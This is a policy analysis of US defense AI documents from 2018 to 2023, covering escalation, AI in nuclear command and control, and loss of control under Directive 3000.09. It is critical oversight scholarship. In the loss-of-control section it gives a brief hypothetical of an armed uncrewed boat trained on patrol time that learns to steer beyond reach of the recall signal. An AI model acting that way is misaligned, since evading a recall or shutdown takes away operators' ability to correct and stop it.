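# Escalation, nuclear command and loss of control in US defense AI strategies, 2018 to 2023

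## The documents, the three risks and the terms

The United States Department of Defense began using artificial intelligence in military operations in earnest in 2017. That April, it launched Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to identify insurgent targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), the Department's unclassified AI spending grew from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $927 million in fiscal year 2020, by which time it reportedly had more than 600 AI projects under way.

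Written policy followed. Between 2018 and 2023 the Department of Defense, with one contribution from a board of outside advisers, produced six documents on AI or autonomous weapons and a review of nuclear policy that included a promise about human control. (Since 2025 the US government has also called it the Department of War, but all seven documents use the older name.) Most of this writing is about how to adopt AI quickly and use it well. But military AI also creates dangers beyond any single battlefield. A war could widen by accident, software could distort a decision about nuclear weapons, or operators could lose control of a system. How fully each document addresses these dangers depends partly on what kind of document it is.

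### Seven documents and their force

Only one of the seven documents, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is a directive, the Department's form of standing order. Directive 3000.09 replaced a 2012 version and binds every part of the Department, including the military services and the commands that fight wars. It is not a law, so the Department can rewrite it. It does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. A program that drafts war plans would fall outside it, even if a commander relied heavily on its drafts.

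Strategies set a direction and leave most of the detail to others. The 2018 AI Strategy, which the Department of Defense published in summary form, was the Department's first strategy devoted to AI. The Department's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) explicitly supersedes it, so nothing in the 2018 strategy is current policy unless a later document repeats it. The Department's Chief Digital and AI Office developed the 2023 strategy, according to a news item from the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks calls it a guide in her foreword.

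The ethics principles exist in two versions, and only the second became official policy. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee that does not speak for the Department of Defense, released its *AI Principles* on October 31, 2019. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* described the recommendations at the time as non-binding. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted a version of them in a memorandum of February 21, 2020, and the Department announced the decision in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The adopted principles were very general, and no named official was answerable for any of them.

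The Department issued its Responsible AI Pathway in June 2022 to put the principles into practice. The Deputy Secretary had prepared for it with a memorandum to the heads of the Department's commands and agencies (Department of Defense, 2021). On its own, the Pathway is an implementation plan, but the 2023 directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the Pathway. The directive therefore gave two fairly soft documents some binding force, but only for weapons.

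The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) is another kind of document, a periodic official statement of US nuclear policy. Part of it is declaratory policy, meaning what a government says publicly about when it would and would not use nuclear weapons. The promise about human control appears in a separate passage on escalation, but it works in much the same way, as a public commitment about how the United States will behave, which a later administration can withdraw.

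| Date | Document | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved June 2018, summary published February 2019 | 2018 AI Strategy (summary) | Department of Defense; its research and engineering office oversaw the strategy's development | Strategy, superseded in 2023 |
| October 2019 | Proposed AI principles | Defense Innovation Board | Outside advice |
| February 2020 | Adopted AI ethical principles | Secretary of Defense | General policy; binding on AI in weapons through the 2023 directive |
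| June 2022 | Responsible AI Pathway | The Department's Responsible AI Working Council | Implementation plan; binding on AI in weapons through the 2023 directive |
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | Department of Defense | Statement of nuclear policy |
| January 2023 | Directive 3000.09 | Department of Defense, policy office | Binding directive |
| November 2023 | Adoption strategy | Department of Defense, Chief Digital and AI Office | Strategy |

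### What is not public

The 2018 text is a 17-page unclassified summary of a classified strategy. Then-Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved the strategy in June 2018, and the Department released the summary the following February, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* interprets the release as partly a response to two opposite complaints, that the Department was too careless about the risks of AI in weapons and that it was too timid in the face of its rivals.

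The nuclear documents are even less open. Lopez (2022), in *DOD releases National Defense Strategy, missile defense, nuclear posture reviews*, reported for the Department's news service that the posture review has both a classified and a public version. The review is separate from the employment guidance, which the President approves and which governs how the military plans to use nuclear weapons, and from the plans themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) pointed out that the public review neither explains how planners choose targets nor gives detail about particular missions.

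The public documents show which dangers the Department acknowledged and what, if anything, it promised to do about them, but they can't show that it ignored a danger. A danger missing from the public text may be covered at length in a classified annex, or nobody may have thought about it. This problem is smallest for Directive 3000.09, which the Department cleared for release in full, and largest for anything nuclear.

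Public silence still matters, though, and for escalation especially. Whether a crisis gets out of hand depends in part on what the other side believes. A secret safeguard can stop a mistake at home, but it cannot reassure a rival who has never heard of it. (Governments do also reassure each other in private, so this point has limits.)

### Unintended escalation

Unintended escalation occurs when a conflict grows wider or more violent without any leader choosing that outcome. It can result from accidents, misreadings or the way systems interact. Suppose an AI tool analyzes radar and radio traffic and reports that a rival's naval exercise looks like preparation for an attack. The commander moves some ships closer as a precaution. The rival sees them and moves its own. Both sides are now nearer to war than either wanted, even though no weapon has misfired and everyone has full control of their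 equipment.

The definition doesn't clearly cover a leader who orders a strike because of a false report, since that leader did choose to fire. The Department of Defense allows for such cases in its posture review, which refers to miscalculation leading to "deliberate or inadvertent nuclear escalation". It still seems reasonable to count the false-report case as unintended, because the leader meant to answer an attack that never happened.

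The narrower term "unintended engagement" is easy to confuse with escalation. The Department of Defense defines it in Directive 3000.09 as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. A drone that hits the wrong truck has carried out an unintended engagement. If the truck's owners then shell an airbase in reply, the conflict has escalated. Preventing mistaken strikes removes one possible cause of a wider war, but it would not have helped in the naval exercise, where nobody fired.

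### AI in nuclear command, control and communications

NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications. It comprises the sensors, links, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry out a President's nuclear orders. Sensors detect a launch, and analysts use software to establish what was launched and where it is going. Officers then brief the President and present the options. Once the President decides, crews receive the order, check that it is genuine and act on it. In the posture review, the Department of Defense argues that survivable, redundant sensors give the President enough time to gather information and deliberate, and it cites technical and procedural safeguards against a mistaken or unauthorized launch. The review lists the warning and attack-assessment systems separately from NC3 in one place. The wider definition, which includes them, is more useful for thinking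 about AI because an error in the sensors affects every later step.

AI could do harm in NC3 without controlling nuclear weapons. For example, warning software could mistake a satellite launch for a missile heading toward the United States, and the officers briefing the President could report the finding as nearly certain. A human would still make the decision, but in response to an attack that was not happening. This risk overlaps with escalation, since a wrong nuclear decision would be the most serious form of it. It needs separate treatment because the systems, safeguards and responsible officials are different, and a rule about drones or patrol boats may not cover it.

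### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Discussions of human control, nuclear or otherwise, usually place the person relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) sets out the standard distinctions. A human is in the loop when a person must act before the system can proceed. A human is on the loop when the system can proceed by itself and the person can only step in to stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene. The nuclear-armed states have made pledges in roughly this language, but the association notes that they have no agreed definitions of how AI may be used in nuclear operations.

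The Pentagon does not use the phrase "in the loop" consistently either. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense asks that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the word "loop" does not occur in the policy text or the glossary. The directive's categories do roughly match the loop terms. In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the target or the specific group of targets, so a human is in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it, so the human is on the loop. The semi-autonomous category even includes some homing missiles that find their target after launch, so a person "in the loop" chooses what such a missile should hit but may have no further control once it is in the air.

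A person in the loop also helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An operator who has approved two hundred correct target suggestions in a row, with a few seconds for each, will probably approve the next one too. The operator formally authorizes that strike, but the decision rests on the software's output. The directive's policy text and glossary do not use the term "automation bias". The closest phrase is "faulty human-machine interaction", one item in a long list of possible causes of failure.

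AI and autonomy are also different, as the Defense Innovation Board pointed out in 2019. An automatic gun can choose and shoot at targets by fixed rules without any AI, while an image classifier can use AI without controlling anything. A rule about one may therefore not cover the other. The board observed that Directive 3000.09, then in its 2012 version, dealt with autonomy in weapons but did not address AI as such.

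### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI or autonomous system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. Both conditions must hold, so a system that makes a mistake but halts when told to is still under its operators' control.

The cause matters because the remedies have little in common. Take an armed patrol boat with no crew aboard that guards a harbor, and suppose it ignores an order to return:

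- **Malfunction.** A coding error garbles the recall message. Better software testing might have caught it.
- **Hostile takeover.** An enemy has broken into the radio link and is giving the boat orders of its own. What was missing was cybersecurity and protection against tampering.
- **The system's own behavior.** The code runs as written and nobody has interfered. But the developers trained the boat's software by rewarding time spent on patrol, and it has learned to steer where the recall signal does not reach. Encryption would be no help here. The developers would have to change the training, and test for conduct that no one had thought to forbid.

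The Pentagon sometimes distinguishes between these causes and sometimes groups them together. Directive 3000.09 refers separately to interference by "unauthorized parties" and to "unanticipated emergent behavior", which testers must analyze. But its definition of "failure" lists coding errors, human error and enemy cyberattacks together. The fifth of the department's AI ethics principles, "Governable", calls for the ability to switch off systems that show "unintended behavior", without specifying a cause. The word "emergent" is also ambiguous. The 2018 summary uses "emergent effects" for what happens when two or more systems interact, which could describe an accidental escalation as easily as a machine's own unwanted behavior.

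### Four questions for each document

With such slippery wording, the fact that a document mentions a danger tells us fairly little. Four questions make the documents comparable:

1. Is the risk named, and in what words?
2. What does the Department give as its cause?
3. What does it require anyone to do about it?
4. Who has to do it?

Only a search of the whole text can establish that the answer to the first question is no. The search has to include near-synonyms, because escalation is often called "miscalculation".

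The documents differ most on the last two questions. The 2018 summary mentions "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents", proposes open dialogue and shared research as the remedy, and assigns the job to "we". Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials, identified by post, to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development can begin.

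## Directive 3000.09: unintended engagements and loss of control in autonomous weapons

Those three approvals apply to fewer weapons than the word "autonomous" might suggest. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", which includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop.

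Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what counts as choosing a target, which the 2023 revision defined. An operator can choose an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a general class of targets is too broad. If an operator sends a weapon into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model, the weapon is choosing the targets and is therefore autonomous.

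The directive's central rule barely changed between 2012 and 2023. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. Neither version defines "appropriate", and the rule still lacked a clear definition in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People can also exercise this judgment well before a weapon fires. For weapons that go to senior review, the 2023 text calls for human judgment in "the envisioned planning and employment processes". A commander may therefore have exercised enough judgment by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, stressed that the directive neither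 bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

### Failure and unintended engagement

The directive's stated purpose is to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. It defines failure very broadly, to include any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality". The listed causes include jamming, decoys, tampering in the supply chain and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

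In 2023 the Department of Defense added a sentence to the directive explaining that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but it makes mistaken uses of force the measure of whether a system is safe enough.

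The 2023 directive also changed the definition of unintended engagement slightly, dropping the 2012 condition that the use of force result in damage. A missile that an autonomous battery fires at an airliner now counts even if it misses.

Both versions depend on what people intended, but neither makes clear how to classify an engagement based on bad information. If an operator mistakes an airliner for a bomber and approves the shot, the engagement was intended on a literal reading, because the operator meant to target that object. One could also argue that it was unintended, because nobody meant to target an airliner.

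### "Loss of control" in 2012 and 2023

The 2012 directive uses the phrase "loss of control" eleven times. Three refer to loss of control "to unauthorized parties", meaning hostile takeover. The other eight refer only to "loss of control of the system", for example where reviewers must check that a design minimizes failures that could lead to it.

In most of these shorter passages, loss of control results from failures, which include malfunctions and coding errors as well as enemy attacks. The 2012 directive therefore most naturally reads as covering both hostile takeover and malfunction. However, the annex on testing provides some evidence against this reading. It uses the short phrase but cites a paragraph that has the long one, so the drafters may have meant the short phrase as an abbreviation, even though it omits the most important words.

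In the 2023 text "loss of control" does not occur at all. Comparing the two versions passage by passage shows what replaced it:

- In seven of the eleven places, the revised passage refers only to "failures".
- In the other four, it refers to unauthorized parties interfering with the system. Three of these had previously mentioned loss of control without giving a cause.
- Four more references to interference by unauthorized parties appear in new rules on monitoring weapons for changes that call for more testing.

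The 2023 directive now covers the hostile cause in separate wording and treats malfunction as part of failure in general. The armed patrol boat from the previous section, which ignores an order to return, shows why this could matter. Under the 2012 wording, its designers had to minimize failures that could lead to loss of control, whether or not the boat fired at anyone. Under the 2023 wording, they have to minimize failures, which means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level. A boat that ignores the order but never fires has clearly failed, but its failure does not count as an unintended engagement.

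The 2023 revision is stronger in other ways. The 2012 directive also required testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", but only where it resulted from the effects of complex operating environments. The 2023 text drops that limit, so the rule now covers behavior that software learned in training. Before a reviewed weapon is fielded, its developers must also show they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct "unintended system behaviors". The directive also incorporates the "governable" principle, including its requirement that systems can be turned off. The requirements for the controls are more modest. Operators need "clear procedures" for deactivating a system, but these work only if the system responds.

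Inside Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and spoke of minor clarifications. If that is right, the drafters probably removed the old phrase to tidy the text, not because they had decided that loss of control no longer mattered. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, had treated loss of control as a danger in its own right, proposing seven principles for using autonomous weapons in combat, partly to reduce the probability of "loss of control of the system or unintended engagements".

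### The senior review

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless an earlier approval or an exemption covers it. Adding autonomy to an existing weapon can trigger a review. So can a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The Department of Defense exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
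- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

Every group except the semi-autonomous one may act autonomously only against "materiel" (roughly, equipment rather than people). The 2023 directive added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

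An exempt weapon does not need senior officials' approval, but it still needs testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment. Department guidance must require programs to document why they are exempt. A working group of officials from the Pentagon's policy, technology, testing, legal and military staffs can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the Department to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs review.

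Weapons that need review go through it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins at a set milestone for major programs and after the preliminary design review for others, so early research needs no senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon, explicitly including a prototype, available for operational use, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon experimental and then sending it on operations.

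| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it in planning and use | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow for it |
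| Engagements | The system keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator; the design and plan of use account for risks to non-targets | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design addresses and minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, and monitoring can pick up changes in environment, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess reliability and show that developers can reprogram the system quickly |
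| AI | Plans exist for following the AI principles and the Responsible AI Pathway | Use will be consistent with both |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The limits on geographic area, the attention to non-targets, the monitoring, the reprogramming test and the AI requirements are additions to the 2012 review.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2023 text lets any one of the three Under Secretaries or the Vice Chairman request a waiver. The 2012 text joined its three reviewers with "and", which may have meant they had to make the request together. Neither version defines urgent need or puts a time limit on a waiver.

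The 2012 directive also specified that a waiver could not cover the legal review, and the 2023 revision removed those words. A separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, because the 2023 waiver applies to the senior review and its checklist. The testing rules are also outside the waiver. But when the senior review is waived, no senior official has to confirm that the legal review and testing took place.

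### A lost link and an unexpected aircraft

Suppose the Navy sends an uncrewed ship through a strait during a crisis. The ship has a missile defense system that can choose its own targets, and an officer on another vessel monitors it over a satellite link, ready to call off a shot. Someone jams the link, and then an unexpected aircraft turns toward the ship.

The directive's requirements apply long before the ship sails. The system appears to be exempt from senior review because it is operator-supervised and defends an uncrewed vessel by engaging equipment. Under the 2012 directive it would have needed the review, because the exemption for defensive weapons covered only "manned" installations and platforms.

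But the exemption from senior review depends on supervision. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Operators can't do that once they lose contact with it. If the weapon is designed to keep choosing targets after losing contact, it seems better to read it as having an unsupervised mode and needing senior review. A program office could answer that the definition concerns the system's design, which a temporary outage doesn't change. If that argument succeeded, the officials who might have asked about jamming would never see the weapon. Even if review were required, the crisis might create the urgent need that justifies a waiver.

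The directive is clearer about testing. Its list of causes of failure includes both "communications degradation" and jamming, and testers must use realistic conditions with an adversary who adapts. A test program that never cut the communications link would therefore be hard to defend.

The 2023 directive has no specific rule for when the link goes down at sea. The 2012 version required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform be designed so that, if it lost communications, it would not select and engage targets that an authorized person had not already selected. That rule would not have covered this ship's autonomous system. The removal of this explicit instruction to design for a lost link may also matter less than it seems. Under the 2012 directive, a weapon that broke the rule could still go ahead if it passed senior review. Under the 2023 text, a supposedly semi-autonomous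 weapon that is meant to pick its own targets after losing contact counts as having an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review too.

Every weapon under the directive must complete engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. If an aircraft approaches a ship while the link to the operator is down, nobody can give that input, so the system must break off any engagement that would fall outside the constraints. But if the commander set the system to fire at anything that flies within five miles of the ship, the aircraft may meet the software's criteria for a legitimate target. The directive has no general instruction to hold fire when a target is unidentified. It leaves that to the law of war and to the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may shoot, and requires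 users to follow both.

If the system fires and the aircraft turns out to be an airliner, this is an unintended engagement. The directive provides for collecting data after a weapon enters service and requires new testing after any software change. It does not require the Navy to ground similar systems, report the incident to the three senior officials or contact the government whose aircraft it was. Other rules may cover some of these steps.

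### What the directive leaves outside

Directive 3000.09 addresses whether an autonomous weapon hits what its commander meant it to hit, but it offers no test for whether hitting that target would start a war. Suppose a weapon shoots down a rival's surveillance plane, and its commander had meant it to fire at any military aircraft that came within a certain distance. The engagement was intended, and every American weapon worked as approved, but the rival may well retaliate and the United States may respond in turn.

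The words "escalation", "miscalculation" and "crisis" do not appear in the 2023 text, from the policy statement to the glossary, or in the 2012 text. A reviewer could still raise the subject. The working group must help the senior officials consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests", and its members include the Joint Staff's strategy and plans directorate. Someone from that office might well ask how a rival would respond to an autonomous missile ship in a strait. But the checklist doesn't require anyone to ask, and it covers one weapon system at a time. The requirement to analyze emergent behavior might be stretched to cover two sides' systems reacting to each other, though the drafters gave no sign that they meant this.

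Decision-support software is mostly outside the directive. The explicit exclusion of systems that are not weapons was new in 2023, but it looks like a clarification, since the earlier directive was also about weapons. Coverage depends on how the software is packaged. If a weapon system's own software points out possible targets to its operator, the directive applies, although the weapon may be exempt from senior review. A separate program that sends the same suggestions to a headquarters is not a weapon, so the directive's rules on testing and interfaces would not apply to it.

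The directive has never covered cyber weapons. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that several other policies governed them and that the Department saw no need to add them at that time, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Leaving them out is reasonable as long as those policies address the same dangers. A rival could see an automated cyberattack on its air defenses as the start of a war, and the directive's senior review would not have covered that attack.

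The 2023 directive neither mentions nor excludes nuclear weapons. Read literally, it would require senior review for a nuclear-armed drone that chose its own targets, and three officials could approve it. But most of the dangers in nuclear command and control arise in systems that are not weapons, and the directive does not cover those systems.

### Critics, defenders and the missing record

Critics and defenders of the directive agree surprisingly closely about what it does. Within days of the first version's release, Gubrud (2012) complained in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the directive presumed the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch found that the 2023 revision did not differ radically from the original and did not adequately address the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic,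 which took part in the same review, argued that the directive could make it easier to develop the weapons.

Defenders largely accept that description and see it as a strength. The advocates and experts quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) liked the revision because it turned a vague review into a procedure that officials can follow, with a flowchart and a working group, while adding no major new limits. People who expect the military to build these weapons anyway will want a clear approval process, though it will not satisfy those who want the weapons prohibited.

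The two sides disagree about whether the review is a real obstacle. CSIS called it "incredibly rigorous". The review is demanding on paper, but almost no public record shows how officials have used it. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that, more than six years after the senior review began, no weapon was known to have gone through it. A defense official asked about this in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons.

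The Pentagon had announced the revision that month as a sign of its commitment to being a "transparent global leader" (*DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*). By October officials were still declining to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy about individual weapons is understandable, but publishing totals would help, because the public can't tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon or how often a Deputy Secretary has granted a waiver.

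### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for adopting AI faster and eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

Although the memorandum loosens the rules in some ways, it requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also asks for "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives. The updated directive must be consistent with this policy, so it could address a system's own behavior more directly than the 2023 text does. The White House is also worried about losing control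 to outsiders, and wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or alter an AI system that the military depends on.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected to the pace in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops in the hope that the host country would expel American forces. This scenario is closer to the politics of a crisis than anything in the directive's checklist. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire that results from the recommendations of decision-support software. The current version covers such software only when it is part of a weapon system.

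Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favored updating the existing definitions. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* argued that definitions had limited effect and that human control had to be built into the weapons. It appeared in the week of the September 3 deadline. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon issued the update then or later.

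Congress may settle some of these questions by law. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would write the 2023 review process into statute. Under the draft, human judgment would require measures including operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The bill would also create a repository for data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure the weapons work as expected against a capable enemy. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

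## The 2018 AI Strategy: accidents and miscalculation under a call for speed

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, whereas the 2018 AI Strategy covered almost everything the military does, including software that helps commanders choose between courses of action. The strategy contained far fewer specific requirements than the directive. In the public summary, the Department of Defense begins by stating that the strategy "directs the DoD to accelerate the adoption of AI", then sets out a five-part approach to doing so. The first four parts concern AI for key missions, shared data and tools, a trained workforce and outside partners. The fifth is "Leading in military ethics and AI safety", which makes safety officially part of the plan to accelerate adoption. *DOD Takes Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Cronk, 2019), the official release notice, listed the same five points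 in the same order.

### The cost of not adopting

The Department of Defense writes in the introduction that the "costs of not implementing this strategy are clear". Without AI, it expects obsolete military systems, weaker alliances, reduced access to markets that would lower the standard of living, and growing challenges to free societies. It gives no comparable list of what could go wrong if the military adopted AI badly or too fast.

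The 2018 AI Strategy uses the word "destabilize" twice, both times about other countries' spending. China and Russia are investing heavily in military AI, and the Department of Defense warns that this spending could end America's military lead and "destabilize the free and open international order". The Department argues that the United States and its allies must adopt AI to safeguard that order.

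This argument is serious because deterrence might fail if a rival's forces became much better than America's, and a war that starts because one side looked weak is no better than one that starts by accident. But the argument makes stability depend on who is ahead, and unintended escalation can also happen when the two sides are evenly matched or the United States is well ahead. A Chinese planner could make the same complaint about American investments.

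The word "risk" appears eight times in the summary. Four uses refer to dangers to troops or civilians that AI would reduce, and three describe how boldly the Department should experiment, as in "calculated risk-taking". Only one refers to a danger from AI itself, in a passage where the Department promises to fund research into systems with "a lower risk of accidents".

The strategy is frankest about AI's faults outside its safety chapter, in the description of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office that was to carry out the strategy. There the Department of Defense acknowledges that putting new technology into complex work creates "new forms of brittleness and error". It proposes bringing research and operations closer together so that researchers learn of problems immediately. Elsewhere it recommends "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale". This is good advice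 for software that predicts when a truck needs a new part, because a wrong prediction wastes a part, but it works less well for software that advises a commander during a standoff, where the first serious failure may be a large one.

### Six commitments on ethics and safety

The safety chapter is about a page and a half long and lists six actions. The last column of this table is an interpretation, since the Department does not link the actions to particular dangers in this way.

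| Action | What the Department undertakes to do | Danger it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles | Consult experts and set out principles for ethics and safety | Depends on the principles |
| Research on robust and secure AI | Fund research on accidents, hacking and unexpected behavior; "consider" emergent effects; develop and share new testing methods | Loss of control; possibly escalation |
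| Explainable AI | Keep funding research that helps users understand why a system produced its output | Automation bias |
| Transparency in research | Hold an open dialogue and do research with other countries | Escalation through misperception or miscalculation |
| Global guidelines | Build channels for military-to-military dialogue, among others | Escalation, if rivals take part |
| Protection of civilians | Look for ways to use AI to reduce civilian casualties | Unintended engagements |

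The research commitment touches on all three causes of loss of control. Accidents include malfunctions, hacking can lead to hostile takeover, and "unexpected behavior" could include behavior a system learned in training. But the summary contains nothing about switching a system off. The Department added that idea to its general AI policy in 2020, with the "governable" principle.

The commitment on explainable AI comes closest to dealing with automation bias. The Department of Defense wants users to "appropriately trust" AI, which implies that they can trust it too much. If a tool reports that a rival's naval exercise looks like preparation for an attack, an explanation showing that the finding rests on two radio intercepts would give an officer a reason to doubt it, though the officer might not have time to check.

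All six actions follow from a commitment to "both near- and long-term AI safety". The summary uses the phrase once and defines neither term. Among AI researchers at the time, long-term safety often meant the problem of keeping very capable future systems under human control. The phrase may refer to that problem or simply mean safety now and later. The summary does not label any of the six actions as near-term or long-term. The JAIC was to concentrate on "near-term execution and AI adoption" and leave longer-term technology to research agencies and laboratories, but the Department did not assign long-term safety to those organizations either. The Center for Public Integrity similarly complained that the summary called for using AI only when it was safe but did not precisely define that standard.

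### "Emergent effects" and "miscalculation"

Two sentences in the chapter come closest to addressing unintended escalation. In the first, the Department of Defense commits to considering "emergent effects" that arise "when two or more systems interact", which it expects to happen often once the military uses AI. This could describe two sides' systems reacting to each other until a crisis gets out of control, even though each system works as designed.

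But the two systems could both be American, such as a drone's navigation software and a jammer on the same ship. The sentence appears in a paragraph about research and testing, so the drafters were probably thinking mainly of engineering. Whether both systems are American matters because the Department can test its own systems together, but it can't test them against a Chinese air-defense network and would have to guess how that network behaves. The wording is also weak, since the Department will "fund" research and "pioneer" testing methods but only "consider" emergent effects.

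In the second sentence, the Department proposes open dialogue and international research on AI "to reduce the chance of misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". Misperception and miscalculation are mistakes that leaders and commanders make about each other, so this proposal is closer to the subject of escalation than anything in Directive 3000.09. The Department does not explain how openness would help. Presumably a rival who knows how reliable American systems are is less likely to assume the worst, and shared research would make everyone's systems less prone to accidents.

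Neither effect would help much once a crisis had begun. Suppose a software error turns an American drone toward a rival's warship. The ship's captain needs to learn within minutes that nobody ordered the turn, and he can't learn that from published research on robustness. He might learn it through a hotline or an agreed signal, but the summary proposes neither. The military-to-military channels could have filled this gap, but the Department of Defense describes their purpose as presenting its vision of ethical and safe military AI to "the broadest-possible audience". It does not say which militaries it wants to talk to, and it names China and Russia only as competitors.

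The Department attached no deadline or measure of success to either sentence and named no office to carry them out. The JAIC had a general duty to "facilitate" work on subjects including safety and multilateral coordination, but nobody had the specific job of studying how American and foreign systems might interact.

*The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley 2018), a white paper from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had presented a fuller version of these ideas six months before the summary came out. It called for military-to-military dialogue and open international research on AI safety. Both texts contain the phrases "security, peace, and stability in the long run" and "the present moment is pivotal". The summary's drafters may well have read the white paper, but there is no public confirmation that they did.

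Eckersley considered complex interactions between military systems, especially those of opposing nations, the greatest risk of military AI, because they could start or escalate a conflict by accident. The white paper therefore recommended that the dialogue produce agreements, with vetting procedures between states to prevent dangerous feedback loops. It also recommended keeping machine learning out of target selection and most command roles for the near future. The Department's summary includes the dialogue but not the agreements, the limits on use or the warning about escalation.

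### Missing words and the classified text

The summary does not contain "nuclear", "crisis", "loss of control", or any form of "escalate" or "catastrophe". "Accidents" appears twice. "Misperception" and "miscalculation" each appear once, in the sentence on openness.

The classified strategy may have covered more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, assessed it together with the public summary as one document. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the strategy listed risks related to AI but did not include ways to reduce them or a plan for responding to them. Only some of its activities had milestones and performance measures. A JAIC official could not tell the auditors why the strategy had left out risks in AI.

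This suggests that classification alone doesn't explain the missing remedies. It doesn't prove that the secret text ignored escalation or nuclear command, because GAO was applying a general management standard for whether an agency has dealt with risks to its own objectives. GAO also noted that a House committee had asked it in 2020 to review what the Pentagon had done to examine the effects and risks of AI for the nuclear mission, and that it planned to address this separately.

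### How readers took it in 2019

Several early readers saw the summary mainly as a case for speed. The Center for Public Integrity wrote that the summary depicted AI adoption "in solely positive terms" and the consequences of holding back as dire, even apocalyptic. The first point is accurate about the introduction but slightly unfair overall, given the passage on brittleness and the safety chapter.

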